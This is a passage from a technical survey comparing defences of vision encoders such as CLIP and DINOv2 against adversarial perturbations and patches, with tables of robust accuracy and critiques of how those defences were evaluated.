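| EVA-CLIP | No | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.009 |
| EVA-CLIP | Yes | 90.9 | 74.0 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 0.363 |

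The booster makes a large difference, but these lengths are still small. A 224 × 224 image has about 150,000 colour values. If they range from 0 to 1, an attack that changes each by 1/255 has a length of 1.5, about three times the average certified length for CLIP. The certificate therefore does not cover even the smallest pixel budget commonly used to test CLIP defences.

Actual attacks needed larger perturbations to succeed than the certificate covers. Xia and colleagues attacked the encoder and both parts of the booster together, trying to lower the similarity. Under an attack that adjusts its own step size, as in AutoAttack, similarity stayed above 0.5 for every CLIP image at perturbation length 1, for 58.2% at length 4 and for 5.4% at length 8. Ordinary PGD, a weaker attack, left 79.8% above 0.5 at length 8, so testing with it alone would have made the system look far more robust.

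### What the bound says about the final answer

A cosine similarity of 0.5 allows a feature to turn by 60°. Whether the answer survives depends on how close the rival answers are. For a classifier that compares the feature with one vector t_k per class, let a_y and a_k be the clean feature's similarities to the winning class y and a rival k, and let ρ be the similarity between the two class vectors. The winner stays ahead of this rival if the similarity between the clean and attacked features is above

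γ = √(1 − (a_y − a_k)² / (2(1 − ρ)))

Suppose CLIP gives a photograph a similarity of 0.26 to "dog" and 0.24 to "cat", and the two text vectors have a similarity of 0.8. Then γ is 0.9995, and turning the photograph's feature by 2° can be enough to change the answer. Now suppose a trained head has two class vectors at right angles, and the feature's similarities to them are 0.9 and 0.1. Then γ is 0.82, and the feature can turn by up to 34° without changing the answer.

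With a trained head for 50 ImageNet classes, σ = 0.5 and the booster, CLIP is correct on 95.9% of clean images. The certificate guarantees a correct answer on 72.6% of images for perturbations up to length 0.5, and on 50.0% up to length 1. Ordinary randomised smoothing gives slightly higher figures, 73.3% and 53.0%. When CLIP has no trained head and must pick the right caption from the COCO dataset, the certified share at length 0.5 is only 3.6%.

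Xia and colleagues explain that answers are easier to certify than features because a feature can move without crossing a decision boundary. This cannot fully explain the numbers. At length 1, no CLIP feature in their tests should have a certified similarity close to 0.5, so certifying half the answers would require γ to be below 0.5 for half the images. γ is that low only if the image's vector lies within 30° of the direction from each rival's class vector to the winner's. If images from three classes all met this condition, the three class vectors would form a triangle with every angle below 60°, which is impossible, so at most two of the 50 classes can have images that meet it.

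The classification certificate probably applies to the output of the trained head, which may vary much less under noise than CLIP's own feature. Each new head would then need its own certificate instead of relying on a single guarantee for the shared encoder. The caption results are harder to explain because there is no head. At σ = 0.25 and length 0.5, 9.3% of captions have a certificate, although none of the ImageNet features reach a certified similarity of 0.5 at these settings.

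The attacks on the classifier are also less informative than they appear. CLIP's accuracy falls only from 86.8% to 86.2% between lengths 0.5 and 16, even though almost no features remain close to their clean versions at length 16. This is one of the warning signs listed above, and it probably occurs because the attack only pushes features away from their clean values, without pushing them towards a wrong class. An attack on the class scores would be a better test.

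The certificate does not cover language models that write their answers word by word, so the evidence for LLaVA comes only from attacks. Under FOA, an attack that steers an image's features towards those of another picture, smoothing alone raised classification accuracy from 3.8% to 70.4% at 16/255, and smoothing with the booster raised it to 87.2%. Xia and colleagues gave the attacker access to the encoder and booster, but they ran each attack in its original configuration and do not describe averaging the gradient over the smoothing noise. An attack that did this, known as EOT, could lower these figures.

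Xia and colleagues run the encoder on 10,000 noisy copies of each image to estimate S for a certificate, but average only eight copies in normal use. The language model runs only once, so the time per image for LLaVA rises from 0.53 seconds with one copy to 0.89 seconds with eight and 4.04 seconds with 64. However, the proof applies to the exact average over all possible noise. Eight copies give a random approximation of that average, so the eight-copy system does not strictly have the certified guarantee.

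## Do the gains carry over to other attacks, backbones and tasks?

The nine systems from NeuroShield-ViT to ReACT-CLIP were tested on different attacks, encoders and tasks. The first table below shows how each system works and what it was trained on, and the second shows how it was tested.

| System | Where it acts | What is trained | Attack used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroShield-ViT | Chosen layers | Nothing (a list of neurons from 50 image pairs) | Not reported |
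| NAP-Tuning | Before every layer | Prompts and correction networks | PGD-5, 1/255 |
| FeaturePurifier | After the last layer | A correction network and a probe | PGD-10, 8/255, plus random noise |
| Robustness Feature Adapter | Between two layers | The adapter, optionally the backbone | PGD on features |
| Robustness Tokens | Transformer input | Ten extra tokens | PGD-30, 8/255, with a noise limit |
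| DEFEAT | After the last layer | Autoencoder, codebook, patch weights and text prompt | Unclear |
| CLIPure | Final embedding | Nothing | None |
| ATAC | Final embedding | Nothing | None |
| ReACT-CLIP | Final embedding | Nothing (two constants fitted on one dataset) | Attacks at four budgets |

| System | Test attacks and budgets | Backbones | Tasks | Attack through the module? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
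| NeuroShield-ViT | FGSM, PGD (budgets not reported); IGO (no fixed budget) | ViT and DeiT, Small and Base | Classification | Not reported, probably no |
| NAP-Tuning | PGD-100 and AutoAttack, 1/255; one test up to 8/255; M-Attack, 8/255 | CLIP ViT-B/16 and B/32 | Classification | Yes, except M-Attack |
| FeaturePurifier | FGSM, 8/255; PGD-20, up to 16/255; a Euclidean limit | DINOv2, three sizes | Finding defects | Both with and without |
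| Robustness Feature Adapter | PGD and AutoAttack, 4/255 or 8/255; CW, DeepFool, ReColor | WideResNet; DeiT, three sizes | Classification | Both on CIFAR, no on ImageNet |
| Robustness Tokens | PGD, AutoAttack | DINOv2, four sizes; OpenCLIP and DeiT-III for feature similarity only | Classification, segmentation | No |
| DEFEAT | PGD-100, 1/255 and 4/255 | CLIP ViT-B/32 with TeCoA weights | Classification | Unclear |
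| CLIPure | Gradient-based part of AutoAttack, 2/255 to 8/255 | CLIP, several sizes | Classification | Described as adaptive |
| ATAC | PGD-10, 4/255 to 127.5/255 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Classification | Both with and without |
| ReACT-CLIP | PGD-10, 1/255 to 32/255; AutoAttack | CLIP | Classification | No |

Seven of the nine systems were tested only on classification. Several of them were tested on more than ten datasets, which differ in classes and image style but not in task.

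### What "other attacks" can mean

A defence may hold up against another algorithm at the same budget, a larger budget, or a different kind of perturbation. Changing the algorithm doesn't change which images the attacker may use, so a defence that resisted every perturbation within 1/255 would resist any algorithm at that budget. This test therefore mainly shows whether the first search was thorough enough. NAP-Tuning loses only one point when AutoAttack replaces PGD. Robustness Tokens loses at most four, but Pulfer and colleagues computed both attacks without the tokens.

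A larger budget includes every smaller perturbation, so accuracy under a thorough attack cannot rise as the budget grows. NAP-Tuning's accuracy falls almost to zero at 8/255. In tests by Malik and colleagues, ReACT-CLIP's accuracy stays close to 60% at every budget, but it is higher at 4/255 (61.0%) than at 1/255 (58.5%), so the attack at 4/255 missed some perturbations that would have worked.

There is less evidence on other kinds of perturbation. When trained on pixel attacks, the Robustness Feature Adapter gave 93.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 77.8% under the colour-shifting attack ReColor. None of the tests in the table uses an adversarial patch, a small region where the attacker can set pixels to any value. Such a patch can be printed as a sticker and photographed with the scene.

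An attack at 8/255 changes all 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 image by up to 3% of their range. A 40 × 40 pixel patch changes only 3.2% of the values, but by any amount. It also hides part of the image, so a module that corrects each token separately has nothing to restore there.

### STRAP-ViT: finding and transforming the tokens under a patch

Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, propose an untrained block that sits just before the transformer's first layer. It works as follows:

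1. Apply a softmax to each token z, which gives a probability distribution p over its coordinates.
2. Measure how far p is from q, the average distribution at the same position in clean images.
3. Select the tokens that are farthest from their reference.
4. For each selected token, randomly choose one, two or three transformations and apply them in random order. The choices are limiting the token's length, shrinking it with a linear map, and applying a softmax.
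5. Pass all the tokens on to the first layer.

The measure in the second step is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

s = √( H((p+q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q) )

where H is the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. Suppose a token has two coordinates and the reference is (0.9, 0.1). A clean token with (0.85, 0.15) scores 0.05, and a token under a patch with (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.32. Chattopadhyay and colleagues observed that tokens under a patch do tend to have higher entropy.

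The next table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet with one patch of 50 × 50 pixels. The three attacks differ in how they design the patch.

| Attack | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 with STRAP-ViT | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with STRAP-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 80.1 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
| Adversarial Patch | 1.2 | 78.3 | 5.0 | 83.8 |
| LaVAN | 0.3 | 78.5 | 4.1 | 82.2 |
| GDPA | 12.9 | 76.1 | 18.7 | 80.6 |

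Results on Caltech-101 are similar. With ViT-B/16, accuracy under the same three attacks is 87.5% to 89.2%, compared with 90.4% for the undefended model on clean images.

Parts of the paper contain errors, however. In a test with several patches per image, the results for two, three and four patches are identical to the GDPA results, both with and without the defence. Only the five-patch result looks usable, and there the defence raises accuracy from 3.1% to 73.4%. One top-five accuracy for DINOv2 is given as 100.3%. The defence also raises DINOv2's clean accuracy by 2.2 points, which is odd because it can only remove information from clean images.

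Chattopadhyay and colleagues' explanation of how many tokens to transform is also inconsistent with the patch sizes. They say that covering half the patch is enough, and use a minimum of two to eight tokens. In ViT-B/16 a token covers 256 pixels, so two tokens cover at most 512 of the 1,600 pixels in a 40 × 40 patch, or 32%. Either the defence transformed more tokens than the minimum, or it works with less than half the patch covered.

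They also tried an adaptive attack that takes all three transformations into account and keeps the patch's score below the highest score in the clean image. It lowered accuracy by no more than 15% from the clean baseline, but they give no table of results or details of the optimisation. They argue that random transformations make such an attack very difficult. But there are only 15 ways to choose and order the three transformations, so an attacker could average over all 15 at every step. The defender can also randomise the transformations' settings, however, which this count does not include.

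STRAP-ViT probably would not help against small perturbations of the whole image. It looks for a few unusual tokens before the first layer, but Islam and colleagues found that a whole-image attack leaves nearly all patch tokens close to their clean versions in the early layers. STRAP-ViT therefore complements the correction modules, which were trained and tested on small changes to the whole image.

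### Filtered-ViT: a different architecture

STRAP-ViT can be added to an existing encoder, whereas *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) builds a new classification pipeline. The pipeline first replaces each pixel with a weighted median of its surroundings, using windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. The weights favour nearby pixels of similar colour and regions that receive more attention. It then makes many copies of the image, hides all but a strip or block of each, and combines a vision transformer's predictions for the copies.

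Hiding most of each copy limits how many copies a patch can affect. If the visible strips are 20 pixels wide and the patch is 22 pixels wide, the patch appears in (22 + 20 − 1)/224, or 18%, of the strips. More patches affect more strips, so Khanal and colleagues add the filter.

Accuracy is 79.8% on clean ImageNet photographs and 46.3% with four LaVAN patches in the corners, each covering 1% of the image. The reported robust accuracy is more than 15% higher than with existing defences. The median filter can smooth a patch's pattern but cannot restore the image beneath it, because a 7-pixel window in the middle of a 22-pixel patch contains only patch pixels.

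This design has a larger drawback for a shared encoder, because a segmentation head or a language model needs one set of features for the whole image, while Filtered-ViT produces votes from many partial views. STRAP-ViT keeps the encoder's usual output, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested it only on classification.

### Retraining a module or moving it

The results for trained modules in the opening tables show only that a design can work on several backbones with a new module for each one. NAP-Tuning needs new refiners for each CLIP model, and Pulfer and colleagues learned new tokens for each encoder. Wu and colleagues used different adapters for WideResNet and DeiT. FeaturePurifier had to be retrained for each DINOv2 model, and it did best with the smallest of these models.

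A trained module often cannot be used with another backbone because the features differ in length. A module built for the 384 numbers in a ViT-S feature cannot take the 768 in a ViT-B feature as input. Even if the lengths match, the same coordinate may represent different things in the two encoders. Suppose a module has learned to subtract 0.4 from coordinate 5. If the new encoder puts the same information in coordinate 90, the module will correct the wrong number.

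A trained pixel denoiser is easier to transfer between encoders because they all take pixels as input. The guided denoiser, trained with Inception-v3, also worked with a ResNet, at least against attacks computed without the denoiser. CLIPure, ATAC and ReACT-CLIP have no trained weights to transfer, but their step sizes, thresholds and fitted constants may need new values for another encoder.

### Dithering as a yardstick on six tasks

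The dithering study by Belousov and colleagues shows how far a defence can generalise without a trained module. They tested DINOv2 on classification, segmentation, depth estimation and image retrieval, and PaliGemma on captioning and answering questions about pictures. The next table gives the DINOv2 results for dithering to three levels followed by a blur, with an attack budget of 3/255. The informed attack takes the rounding into account.

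| Task and measure | Clean, no defence | SIA, no defence | Clean, dithered | SIA, dithered | Informed SIA, dithered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy (%) | 94.9 | 0.4 | 90.8 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
| Segmentation, overlap (%) | 79.3 | 21.3 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 63.2 |
| Depth, error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 4.11 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Retrieval, average precision (%) | 84.5 | 0.6 | 77.1 | 71.7 | 70.8 |

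The same setting recovers most of the performance on all four tasks. On PaliGemma, it helps under attack but causes a larger drop in performance on clean images. It raises the captioning score from 5.8 to 16.6 under SIA but lowers it from 24.9 to 18.7 without an attack. Accuracy on counting questions rises from 32.4% to 52.1% under attack and falls from 72.7% to 56.8% on clean images.

Dithering can also be used with different encoders without retraining. With three levels and no blur, retrieval precision under SIA is 72.0% for the small DINOv2 model, 82.8% for the base model and 88.9% for the large one. This rise with model size is the opposite of the trend with FeaturePurifier, though the tasks and attacks differ. The best setting still depends on the encoder, because adding blur lowers the large model's precision to 83.2%.

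Much of the protection comes from the blur. Under PGD, classification accuracy is 88.6% with the blur alone and 89.0% with dithering added. Dithering helps more under SIA, where it adds about 10 points. A plain blur is therefore a useful comparison for a correction module that has been tested only against PGD attacks that ignore the module.

The informed attack's small effect is weaker evidence for the defence than it seems. The attack rounds the image and uses a straight-through gradient, but Belousov and colleagues do not describe including the blur. A blur is fixed and differentiable, so an attacker could compute exact gradients through it and look for smoother patterns that survive it.

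The rounding also seems to have weakened the attack. When the attack rounded the image at every step, the undefended classifier kept 91.6% accuracy, compared with 0.4% under ordinary SIA. Rounding to three levels puts the thresholds about 128 brightness levels apart, so a change of up to 3 brightness levels leaves the rounded value of most pixels unchanged and gives the attack almost no information about whether its changes are working. Rounding at only half the steps made the attack stronger and gave the figures in the table, but a smoother approximation might make it stronger still.

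### CLIP defences under one protocol

Belousov and colleagues compared dithering only with other input transformations, not with feature correction. For CLIP, *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences with the same attacks on 16 datasets. (This is not the team that tested shared weaknesses in purifiers.) The eight include none of the nine systems in the opening tables, and the paper mentions CLIPure only when discussing earlier work. Of the eight, TTC is one of the closest to those systems, but it moves the embedding by changing the pixels.

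Their own defence, BaP, combines a detector with a repair step. It edits one weight matrix W in the sixth layer:

W′ = W + y·tᵀ / ‖t‖²

Here t is a direction in which clean images cause little activity but attacks cause a large shift. The output direction y is rarely active for clean images. An activation equal to t adds exactly y to the output, so a strong response along y indicates an attack. Wang and colleagues built this detector from 1,000 ImageNet photographs attacked at 1/255 and used it unchanged on the other datasets and at 4/255.

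If the response exceeds a threshold, BaP changes the pixels slightly in three steps. The first two push the embedding away from its current position, and the last moves the features towards those of clean images. The first two steps provide most of the benefit, raising average robust accuracy from 22.3% to 52.3%. So here too, disrupting the attack seems to matter more than moving the features towards clean ones.

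The next table gives average robust accuracy on CLIP ViT-B/16 at 4/255. Wang and colleagues report results for four groups of datasets, and the averages here weight each group by its number of datasets. The AutoAttack results use only one of its targeted gradient attacks.

| Defence | PGD, 1/255 (%) | PGD, 4/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BaP | 52.3 | 42.3 | 22.1 |
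| R-TPT | 51.2 | 35.4 | 30.5 |
| Low-pass filter | 34.5 | 22.5 | 18.6 |
| Anti-Adv | 34.4 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| TTC | 24.5 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| ET3 | 19.6 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| HD | 11.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

(The eighth defence, TTE, reached 23.7% at 1/255. Its results at 4/255 are missing here because two of the groups have identical figures, which looks like a copying error.)

BaP leads R-TPT by about 7 points under PGD but trails it by about 8 under AutoAttack. Which method leads also depends on the encoder. At 1/255, BaP leads on all four groups of datasets with ViT-B/32, but R-TPT leads on three of the four with ViT-L/14. R-TPT takes 176 milliseconds per image, compared with 31 for BaP, averaged over clean and attacked images.

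The low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and needs no training, does better than TTC and ET3 in every column. It is as useful a baseline for CLIP as the blur is for DINOv2.

Wang and colleagues describe an adaptive attack only for BaP. It is designed to fool the edited model while keeping the detector's response low, and it reduces accuracy on ImageNet from 39.6% to 27.2% at 1/255. The attack's formula does not include the repair step, so an attack that included it might lower accuracy further.

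BaP's gains largely disappear in image captioning. Under M-Attack at 16/255, LLaVA's captions score 21.1 out of 100 without a defence and 24.6 with BaP, so BaP recovers little of the meaning lost to the attack. It barely changes the score on clean images.

### Why averages from different papers cannot be ranked

The accuracies reported for NAP-Tuning and CLIPure-Cos under attack differ by 24 points, but this gap reflects differences in dataset, budget, encoder and attack as well as in the defence. NAP-Tuning averages 48.9% over 11 datasets under AutoAttack at 1/255, and reaches only 28.3% on ImageNet. CLIPure-Cos reaches 72.6% on ImageNet under the gradient-based part of AutoAttack at 4/255. The CLIPure tests also used a different CLIP encoder, which without a defence classifies 74.9% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 66.7% for the one in the NAP-Tuning tests.

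The choice of datasets alone can make a difference that large. At 1/255, the same BaP defence averages 62.9% on the six general datasets and 38.0% on the four specialised ones, which include satellite images and tissue samples.

Results for the same defence also vary between papers. At 4/255, TTC's robust accuracy averages 19.7% in tests by Su and Balogh but 8.5% in tests by Wang and colleagues, who used a different CLIP model and a different set of datasets. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy would partly correct for dataset difficulty, but not for how much the attacker knows about the defence, which strongly affected ATAC's results.
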